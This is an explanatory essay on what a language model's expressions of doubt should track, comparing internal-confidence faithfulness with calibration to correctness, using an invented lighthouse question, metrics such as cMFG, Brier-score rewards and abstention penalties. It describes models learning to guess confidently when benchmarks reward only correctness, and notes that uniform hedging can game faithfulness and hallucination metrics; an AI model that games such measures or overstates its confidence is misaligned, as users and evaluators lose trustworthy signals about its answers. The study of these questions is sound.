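# Whose Uncertainty Should an AI's Expressions of Doubt Track?

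## What a model's "I'm not sure" could be about

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often express doubt in their answers. An answer may open with "I think" or end with "but I'm not certain". Linguists call phrases that weaken a claim in this way hedges. A model can also decline to answer, usually by saying something like "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. People use both hedges and abstentions to decide what to check. When a colleague hedges, the listener normally assumes the doubt is the colleague's own. It is less obvious whose doubt a language model is expressing, because the model learned its hedges from text that other people wrote, and because developers can train it to attach them to almost anything they can measure.

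Suppose someone asks a model in which year the lighthouse at Skerrin Head, an invented place, changed from oil to electric light. In 20 fresh conversations, the model answers 1926 14 times, 1924 three times, 1931 twice and 1919 once. Its developers have also tested it on thousands of other factual questions, and when its answers were this consistent, they were right 55% of the time. Of the annotators who write or label the developers' training and test data, 10% know the year. Lighthouse historians all agree on the year because the keeper's log records the date.

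That gives 0.70, 0.55, 0.10 and, for expert disagreement, zero. Whether a model should answer "I'm fairly sure it was 1926" depends on which of these "fairly sure" should express. The phrase suits 0.70 well enough but overstates 0.55. An answer based on the annotators' 10% would instead mention how obscure the question is, and one based on the historians' agreement would not hedge.

### Where the 0.70 comes from

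A language model without a search tool generates its answer one token at a time rather than looking the year up. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The draw is random, so the same question can get different answers.

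For simplicity, we can treat the year as a single token, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for the four dates. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities before the draw. Raschka shows that a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. This raises 1926 to about 0.93, so it would come up about 18 or 19 times in 20 instead of 14. A temperature of 2 takes square roots, which lowers 1926 to about 0.47. At a temperature of zero, many systems pick the most likely token every time, so all 20 answers agree. None of this changes the network's weights, the stored numbers that hold what it learned. So 0.70 means little without the temperature that produced it, and an estimate of 0.70 from only 20 draws has a standard error of about 0.10.

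Researchers also have to decide which answers count as the same. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) draw 20 further answers and score the original by the share that do not contradict it. "Probably 1926" and "some time in the 1920s" would both count in favour of 1926. This score estimates what is usually called internal confidence, meaning how strongly the model favours an answer. Other researchers estimate it directly from the token probabilities, or from activations, the intermediate values that the network computes to produce an output.

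The model samples the words of its hedge the same way it samples the date. "Fairly" and "sure" have their own probabilities, and the model often generates them before the year. Sampling doesn't force those probabilities to follow the spread of dates, and training may or may not make them match. A user who asks once sees only one date and one hedge, and would have to ask 20 times to get the tally of 14 in 20.

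### What the hedge might report

A model's "I'm not sure" could be about the model's own state. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. On that reading, "fairly sure" expresses the 0.70. The agreement between a model's words and its internal confidence on each answer is called faithfulness. A model that gave the same false year for a lighthouse 20 times out of 20, without hedging, would still be faithful. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes".

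A reader who wants to know the year probably cares more about the chance that the answer is right, which is the 0.55. This figure is calculated from the model's track record on a class of answers, not from the single answer, and somebody has to choose the class. The model is right 55% of the time across all factual questions with this level of consistency, but the figure could easily be 30% for questions about minor lighthouses.

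Researchers judge confidence scores against correctness in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many answers, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect). Yona, Geva and Matias give the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated but unable to discriminate. In the lighthouse case, the raw 0.70 is 15 points too high if read as the probability of being right. A developer could fix the calibration by replacing each consistency level with the share of answers at that level that were right, so that 0.70 became 0.55. This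 would not change the discrimination as long as the levels kept their order.

A hedge could also express question difficulty, meaning how often some stated population gets the question wrong. That rate is 90% for the annotators, but it might be 2% for lighthouse historians and different again for a set of other language models, so a difficulty figure is incomplete without a population. Difficulty is also a poor guide to whether a particular model will answer correctly. A model that had the keeper's log in its training text might always get the question right, even though nine people in ten would miss it.

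The remaining possibility is that "I'm not sure" is about the people themselves, either what they don't know or what they disagree about. If an annotator who does not know the date writes "I'm not sure" as the example answer for a model to learn from, the answer reflects one person's ignorance. Disagreement is the spread of answers among people who have looked into the matter. There is none about the date, but historians might split evenly on whether electrifying the lamp was a mistake. Even if a model gave the same verdict in all 20 samples, a reader would still want to know about that split.

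Anyone who builds a test of abstention has to make the same choice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, describe two ways of deciding which questions deserve an "I don't know". Some test designers use one list for all models. They count questions drawn from Wikipedia as known, because training text usually includes Wikipedia, and questions about the future, or without scientific consensus, as unknown. Other designers make a list for each model by sampling several answers to each question and counting it as known if enough of them are right. If Skerrin Head had a Wikipedia article, the date would count as known under the first scheme. Under the second, with a threshold of one half, it counts as known if the true year is 1926 (14 of 20 answers right) and unknown if the true year is 1924 (three of 20), although the model behaves identically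 in both cases.

Some hedges reflect none of this. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes how people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. A model that learned from such people can produce "you may want to double-check that" even when the phrase doesn't reflect any measure of uncertainty.

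### Ignorance, and ambiguity or chance in the matter itself

The doubt about the lighthouse is ignorance, which reading the log would resolve. Other doubts would remain after any amount of reading. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, which no further training would help a model predict at better than 50%. And some questions have more than one right answer because they leave something out. In *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in chatbots, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country.

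Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty lies in the matter itself. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, which refers to the rolling of dice. English roughly marks the difference with pronouns. In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) treat "I" as a sign that the doubt comes from the speaker's knowledge and "it" as a sign that it comes from the world. By that convention, "I'm not sure when the film came out" misdescribes the doubt of a model that knows every release date but not which country the user means. It would be better for the model to say which date it assumes the user wants. Yona, Aharoni and Geva suggest "If you mean the global premiere date", followed by the date. They keep "I'm not sure,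 but I think" for questions such as when an airline first served a meal, where the model may not know the answer.

A bare percentage cannot carry this distinction. Take a fair coin, and beside it a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with even odds on which. For the next toss the right prediction is 50% heads in both cases. A standard formula, which Kirchhof and colleagues discuss, splits the total uncertainty about an outcome *y* into two parts:

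total uncertainty = average uncertainty about *y* once the true model is known + what learning the true model would reveal about *y*

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. Measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the fair coin scores 1 + 0 and the trick coin 0 + 1. The totals are equal, but one look at the trick coin removes all of its uncertainty, while no amount of inspection reduces the fair coin's.

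The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than the formula implies. Someone who knew the exact speed and spin of a fair coin could predict the toss better than chance, so whether the doubt counts as chance or ignorance depends on what the analyst treats as knowable. A chatbot can change the classification mid-conversation by asking "In which country?", which turns an ambiguity in the question into missing information that the user can supply. Specialists disagree even about the trick coin. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, those who measure epistemic uncertainty by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree find it at its maximum, while those who measure it by how many hypotheses remain find it close to zero, because only two are left.

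Papers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in conflicting ways. Under the usual convention, which the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) follows, a question's ambiguity is aleatoric and a model's lack of knowledge is epistemic. Yona, Aharoni and Geva reverse the two terms, so a reader who assumes the usual meanings will think their paper is about the opposite problem. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible difficulty of the task itself, which is easy to confuse with difficulty for a population. The lighthouse question is too hard for 90% of the annotators, but its difficulty is not irreducible. "Ignorance" and "ambiguity or chance" are clumsier terms, but nobody has yet reversed their meanings.

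### Where a model can learn to hedge

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can teach it something different about when to express doubt. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The hedges in that text express its writers' doubts. When someone on a forum types "I think it was 1926", the network learns that such words tend to appear in such contexts. Hedging also varies by genre. Encyclopaedia writers rarely hedge, and *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes how a model can pick up their authoritative tone from the text alone and apply it to things it has no information about.

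A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further to reproduce example answers. Barolo notes that the objective is still next-token prediction, now on pairs of instructions and good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, used about 13,000 responses written by people. Developers now often use millions of examples and generate many of them with other models. If the example response to the lighthouse question is "I'm not sure", training raises the probability of those words, whether the model would otherwise have answered 1926 every time or given a different year each time.

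Preference training usually comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that this second network scores highly. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, also describes a shorter method, direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no second network. With either method, the effect on hedging depends on the judges' taste. Judges who like firm answers will make hedges rarer, including deserved ones, while judges who like modesty can fill the output with caveats, and they can have either preference without knowing the correct answer.

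The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a way of improving performance where factual correctness matters, as in mathematics and code. A program checks each answer and assigns a reward. Suppose it gives one point for the right year and zero otherwise. On questions like this one, a guess then earns 0.55 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so the model learns to abstain less often. "It was 1926" and "I'm fairly sure it was 1926" earn the same reward because the program checks only the year, so whether the model hedges depends on habits from the earlier stages. Developers can also have the model state a probability and reward it with a scoring rule, a formula under which an honest probability earns the most on average. Many models trained this way also write out a chain of thought, or intermediate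 reasoning, before they answer, and it can contain hedges that never reach the final reply.

Reinforcement learning has another limit. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, it reshapes the attempts a model already makes and "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If none of a model's sampled answers ever contains "I'm not sure", a reward for well-placed doubt has no effect, and the developers have to supply some examples first.

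## The view that doubt should report the model's own state

On one view, "fairly sure" should express the model's internal confidence, which is 0.70 for the lighthouse model's answer of 1926. Yona, Aharoni and Geva argued for this view in 2024, and Yona, Geva and Matias extended it in May 2026. They treat "I'm not sure" as an honest warning that the model could easily give a different year if asked again, which is worth knowing whether or not 1926 is correct.

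A user can check this kind of hedge by asking the model about Skerrin Head 20 times and counting how often it gives each answer. To check a hedge about the chance of being right, the user would need the keeper's log and a large set of other questions with known answers.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva also argue that calibration requires a model to tell which of its claims are true, which a model trained to predict text may be unable to do. A model that can't do this could achieve calibration only by hedging every answer equally, and nobody could use those hedges to decide what to check. Much of the case for this view depends on their claim that internal confidence is "in principle always available to the model".

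### Scoring a single answer

The measurement begins with one answer, say "The light at Skerrin Head went electric in 1926". A second language model, the judge, extracts each claim in the answer and scores its decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. Yona, Aharoni and Geva used Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge and gave it a few examples. In these, a claim introduced by "I think" gets 0.8, and an answer that offers two possible episodes of a television series gets 0.5 for each. They also added stock phrases such as "highly likely" to 100 answers, and the judge's scores generally agreed with the probabilities that survey respondents had given the same phrases.

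The judge also checks the claim against the 20 repeat answers used to estimate internal confidence. For the lighthouse, six of them contradict 1926, so the figure is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70. The score for the whole answer is:

faithfulness = 1 − the mean gap between decisiveness and internal confidence, over all the claims in the answer

If the judge gives the flat statement a decisiveness of 0.95, the gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. A heavily caveated answer with the same date and a decisiveness of 0.45 would also score 0.75, because the formula penalises too much doubt as heavily as too little. "I'm fairly sure it was 1926", with a decisiveness of 0.75, would score 0.95.

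Testing for contradiction is deliberately lenient. An older method treats two answers as the same only if each implies the other, so it would count "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as different answers for Barack Obama's birthplace. But leniency makes vague claims look confident. Only three of the 20 lighthouse answers (1931 twice and 1919 once) contradict "some time in the 1920s", so that claim has an internal confidence of 0.85.

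The measure suits hedged answers but is a poor guide to abstention. The judge is instructed to treat a reply that avoids the question as contradicting nothing, so a model that answered 1926 once and then declined to answer 20 times would be scored as fully confident. If the first answer is an abstention, the researchers exclude it from the score.

### Averaging over many answers

A plain average of faithfulness over many questions would overrate confident models. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence. A model whose internal confidence averages 0.9 would score 0.9 without ever adjusting its wording.

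Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten bin averages with equal weight. For a model that never hedges, the bin averages run from about 0.05 to about 0.95, and their mean is 0.5.

Yona, Geva and Matias treat a cMFG of 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores internal confidence, but some wording of this kind scores higher. Suppose a model gives every answer the same decisiveness *d*. The average gap between decisiveness and confidence, across the full range of internal confidence, is then (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²)/2, and cMFG is one minus that gap. With *d* = 1, cMFG is 0.5. Putting "I think" in front of every answer, which has a decisiveness of 0.8, gives 0.66, and a constant decisiveness of 0.5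 gives 0.75. They rightly dismiss uniform hedging because it provides no signal, but their preferred metric scores it above the baseline.

cMFG can also be too harsh. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, point out that some models never have low internal confidence, which leaves the lower bins empty. If a model's confidence stays between 0.6 and 1.0 and researchers fill the six empty bins with 0.5, a perfectly faithful model scores only 0.70. Their revised metric, cMFG*, puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and weights each bin by the width of the range it covers. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, use it too. It does nothing about uniform hedging, and can make that problem worse. For a model whose confidence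 runs from 0.4 to 1.0, a constant decisiveness of 0.7 scores 0.85.

The first results, now dated, come from Yona, Aharoni and Geva, who tested Google's Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They took questions from PopQA, which covers people and works that are often obscure, and Natural Questions, which consists of real users' queries. They left out ambiguous questions so that any remaining doubt would come from the model's lack of knowledge. The table gives the lowest and highest cMFG among the five models.

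| Instruction to the model | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Answer less specifically if unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if unsure, with four worked examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

With the plain prompt, none of the models hedged, although even the most confident had an average internal confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. The 0.70 score came from Gemini Ultra, and it fell to 0.53 on the same questions when the worked examples were added. When the models did hedge, their decisiveness correlated only weakly with their internal confidence. They hedged some claims that they would have repeated if asked again, and they stated others without hedging that they would have contradicted.

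Yona, Geva and Matias wrote in 2026 that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A model could score in most of that range by adding "I think" to every sentence, so a score of 0.65 is weak evidence that the model's hedges carry any information.

### Reading the spread of answers from a single run

Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that a model can ever perfectly separate its true claims from its errors. They think faithfulness is a more attainable goal because everything it depends on is inside the model. The model only has to detect an internal confidence of, for example, 0.6 and choose words to match, without finding out whether that number corresponds to anything in the world. They call this "a fully observable, closed-loop problem" and expect better training data, training methods and architectures to solve it.

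This argument has a gap, because the 0.70 describes 20 runs and the user gets a hedge from only one. Anyone who has the weights can measure the spread of answers by running the model repeatedly, but this doesn't show that the computation behind a single answer includes that spread. Even if the year were one token, the network would calculate the four probabilities only when it reached that token, often after it had written the hedge. With longer answers, no single step contains the whole spread, because the model can phrase each date in many ways.

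Temperature is a further difficulty because it changes the spread of answers without changing the network's activations as it processes the question. Models also seem unable to infer their own temperature. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, and it usually replied that it didn't have one.

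In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one. Overall, the models did no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than another model's. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring internal confidence at one fixed temperature. A hedge then describes the model at that temperature, and users who run the model at a lower one will find it more repetitive than they would expect from its hedges.

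There is good evidence that a single run contains information about the spread of answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, which measures how scattered the answers are. (The 20 lighthouse answers come to about 1.3 bits, and 20 identical answers would come to zero.) They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations of one run whether the entropy would be high or low. The probe detected the signal even at the last token of the question, before the model had generated any of its answer. So a model could have a basis for writing "fairly sure". But the probe is separate from the model, which may not use the same information when it expresses doubt.

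Prompting alone does not seem to get models to put the information into words. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to summarise, in one reply, all the answers they might give. To score a summary, they hid one word of a fresh answer and had a judge model predict it twice, once from the summary and once from 50 sampled answers. A lower score is better and means the two predictions were closer.

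Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.091 (lower is better) when it gave its most likely answer. It did slightly worse when asked to summarise the possibilities (0.094), and worse still when it reasoned first (0.096). It improved, to 0.084, only when the researchers sampled 20 of its answers and gave them back to it to summarise. On 36% of the questions, the summary written after reasoning offered alternatives even though the model's sampled answers all agreed. Four models trained to reason using verifiable rewards had the same problem.

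Training works better. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, OLMo2 13B, on answers whose hedges matched its own internal confidence. The model reached a cMFG of 0.78, or 0.80 with a different list of hedges, only slightly above the 0.75 that uniform hedging can reach. The hedges in such training data go out of date if the model's knowledge changes.

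Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence. They trained models to attach a number to each sentence and rewarded numbers close to the consistency of the model's sampled answers. Across ten test sets, cMFG* rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. On PopQA, the trained models did about equally well at every level of internal confidence. A constant number might in principle reach the same cMFG*, but it would fit badly at the highest and lowest levels. One run can therefore give a usable estimate of how consistent 20 runs would be, at least in small models trained for this.

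It is less clear how far this carries over to new kinds of question. The reinforcement learning used only PopQA, but a preliminary round of fine-tuning had already given the models examples from all ten test sets. A trained model might also rely on a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, a risk that Yona, Geva and Matias acknowledge. Because the faithfulness score depends only on outputs, a model using this shortcut would still score well as long as rare names and scattered answers occur together.

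### Counting only confident errors as hallucinations

People usually call a model's false statements hallucinations. Yona, Geva and Matias would restrict the word to confident errors, meaning false information given without appropriate qualification. If the keeper's log shows that the lighthouse changed over in 1924, "It was 1926" is a hallucination, while "It was probably 1926, but I'm not certain" is a mistaken hypothesis that warns the reader it may be wrong. Under the usual definition, a model can avoid hallucinating only by abstaining whenever it is in doubt, which means withholding many correct answers.

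In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) independently reach a similar definition. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so.

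The two definitions differ on whether any expression of doubt is enough. Kim and colleagues treat a response as confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. By that definition alone, a developer could eliminate hallucinations by putting "I'm not sure, but" in front of every answer. Yona, Geva and Matias guard against this by requiring the qualification to be appropriate, which they take to mean matching the model's internal confidence.

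Neither definition makes a model more accurate. If a building did not open in 1926, a plaque that says "probably 1926" still gives the wrong date. Similarly, a developer who teaches a model to hedge may report fewer hallucinations even though the model makes as many errors as before. A fair report would give both the number of hallucinations and the total number of errors.

### The model that is consistently wrong

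The main objection to this view is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Yona, Aharoni and Geva raised this case themselves in 2024, imagining a model that had learned from conspiracy channels and was sure of some falsehood. Calibration would require the model to say something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure", but they object that this would misrepresent its state. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that only more knowledge can remove these "honest mistakes", which they still count as hallucinations, though faithful ones.

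That is a consistent position, but it leaves the reader unprotected when a warning would help most. A hedge on the conspiracy claim would help the reader but lower the faithfulness score. Yona, Geva and Matias compare a faithful model to a doctor whom patients trust because the doctor separates firm diagnoses from hypotheses. Patients trust that doctor because the firm diagnoses are usually right, and they would not be reassured by a doctor who confidently gave the same wrong diagnosis every time.

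Errors of this kind are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters for consistent errors, where a model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all agreed with it. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. If that pattern holds for today's much stronger models, faithful hedging will leave a growing share of their errors unmarked.

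Tan and colleagues also tested whether the entropy of repeated answers could pick out the errors. It detected inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse. This was nearly inevitable because consistent errors don't vary at all, while some correct answers vary a little, so the method rates the errors as less likely to be wrong than those correct answers.

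Two details weaken the objection. First, Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more alike. At that setting, the lighthouse model, with its 0.70 probability for 1926, would give that answer in all 15 samples about one time in three, but it would almost never do so at a temperature of 1. A hedge might therefore flag some of the consistent errors they found if researchers measured internal confidence at the higher temperature. Second, Kim and colleagues found that models often get a question right when somebody rephrases it without adding any hints, and they recommend trying about ten versions. A model that gives the same answer twenty times to one phrasing may therefore still be uncertain in a way that a different phrasing would reveal.

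Tan and colleagues also found that probes trained on the models' activations separated consistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 when trained and tested on the same set of questions. So the activations can contain signs of an error even when all the samples agree. A hedge that follows the spread of the answers leaves out those signs, although they are equally part of the model's own state. This is a problem for the view, because anyone who holds it has to decide which part of the model's state doubt should report.

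A reader who can't see a model's activations can check its answer better by asking a different model than by asking the same one again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B kept repeating a wrong answer.

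## The view that doubt should match the chance of being right

On this view, "fairly sure" should match the lighthouse model's 0.55 chance of being right, because a reader usually wants the right year and doesn't care how often the model would give the same answer.

The practical argument for this view is that one number can serve people with different stakes. If a model gives 1926 at 55%, a quiz contestant who loses nothing by guessing should write it down, but a mason about to carve the date into a plaque should check the keeper's log first. If answers given at 70% were reliably right seven times in ten, both could compare the model's figure with the risk they are willing to take, without knowing how the model works. The view can also accommodate a model that gives the same false year 20 times out of 20, because its developers can check how often such consistent answers have been right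 on similar questions and have the model report that figure.

The meaning of "the chance of being right" is less obvious for a single answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that once a model has written its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1. Any probability in between reflects what the predictor doesn't know or can't compute. The figure therefore depends on the information used to estimate it, and both the 0.55 for all factual questions and a lower figure for questions about minor lighthouses could be perfectly calibrated.

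Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to predict its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the training label, according to Damani and colleagues. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) prompted models to output "true" or "false" and used the probabilities of those words to measure confidence. Both approaches suggested that models had usable information about their own accuracy, but later training could damage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that it was less so after reinforcement learning. Much of the difference comes from how each stage scores the model.

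### Why the Brier score rewards an honest probability

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and charges the squared gap between that outcome and *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. On average, the model pays:

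*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different number. The term before it is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. For 1926, with *p* = 0.55, the expected penalty is 0.2475 if the model states 55%, 0.27 if it states 70% and 0.45 if it states 100%.

Squaring the gap between *q* and the outcome means that honesty gives the best expected score. If the penalty were the plain gap, the expected penalty would be 0.495 for an honest 55% but only 0.45 for a claim of certainty, so a model would learn to state 100% whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it rewards honesty in this way. The logarithmic score, in which the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also proper.

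Pretraining uses the logarithmic score on text, which helps explain why GPT-4 was well calibrated at that stage. Kalai and colleagues show that if a pretrained model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the outputs it favours, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss. Ordinary training therefore tends to remove the bias. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness lacks this correction, because the reward does not depend on the model's confidence.

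### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put confidence back into the reward. They could not use the Brier penalty alone, because a model could then answer "1066", state a confidence of 0% and pay nothing, while an honest 1926 would cost it 0.2475. They therefore add a point for being right:

reward = 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one

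The expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For any given answer, the model again earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns *p*², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its chance honestly. An honest 1926 earns about 0.30 on average, and the 1066 trick earns zero. The logarithmic score would fail here because its penalties have no upper limit. Combined with a point for correctness, it would give the honest 1926 about −0.14, and the trick would earn more.

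To test the method, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They supplied these paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones, but removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the evidence was often incomplete. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a number for its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness only.

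The table gives accuracy, AUROC and expected calibration error. To calculate this error, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence (ten here) and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
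| HotpotQA | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other test sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other test sets | With Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, with a loss of less than a point of accuracy. This is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison model had the same figures as a model that claimed 100% for every answer. With 63% of answers right, such a model would have a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% for every answer would have a calibration error of about zero without any training in self-assessment. Its Brier score would be about 0.235, only a little worse than the trained model's 0.21. The trained model's AUROC of 0.69 is stronger evidence that its stated confidence carries information about individual answers, though not a great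 deal.

The training seems to matter more than the extra reasoning. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

On unfamiliar questions the numbers were much less reliable, with a calibration error of 0.21. They were also inconsistent across answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in answers that contradicted one another, which should total no more than 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other test sets, as if the lighthouse model had given 70% to 1926 in one conversation and 60% to 1924 in the next.

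### Giving "I don't know" a price

Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, approach the same goal through abstention. They first explain why a pretrained model makes things up. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

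A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, as does rewarding only correctness. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades on a scale of one to ten and may still score that answer below one containing a fabrication. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests will end up with models that guess.

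Their remedy is to put a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give 2, which corresponds to a target of two thirds.) The lighthouse model's answer of 1926 would average 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.80, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = +0.20, so the model should give it. If the target were 0.5, a wrong answer would lose one point, and the model should answer 1926 because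 that would average +0.10.

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this sort. The new element is telling the model the target, so that the same model can be the best at every target by abstaining at the right moments. Without that information, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains each do well under some penalties and badly under others. Testers can check this by varying the target and counting right and wrong answers, and the model never has to state a probability.

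The Brier-based reward can be derived from confidence targets. Multiplying the points at each target *t* by 1 − *t* doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, and it means that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. A model with confidence *q* answers at every target below *q* and abstains at every target above it. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer therefore earns *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong one loses *q*²/2. Doubling these amounts gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. One stated probability can thus replace a series of decisions about whether to answer, which is useful to a developer who can't know how much a mistake would matter to the reader, who might be taking a quiz or carving a plaque.

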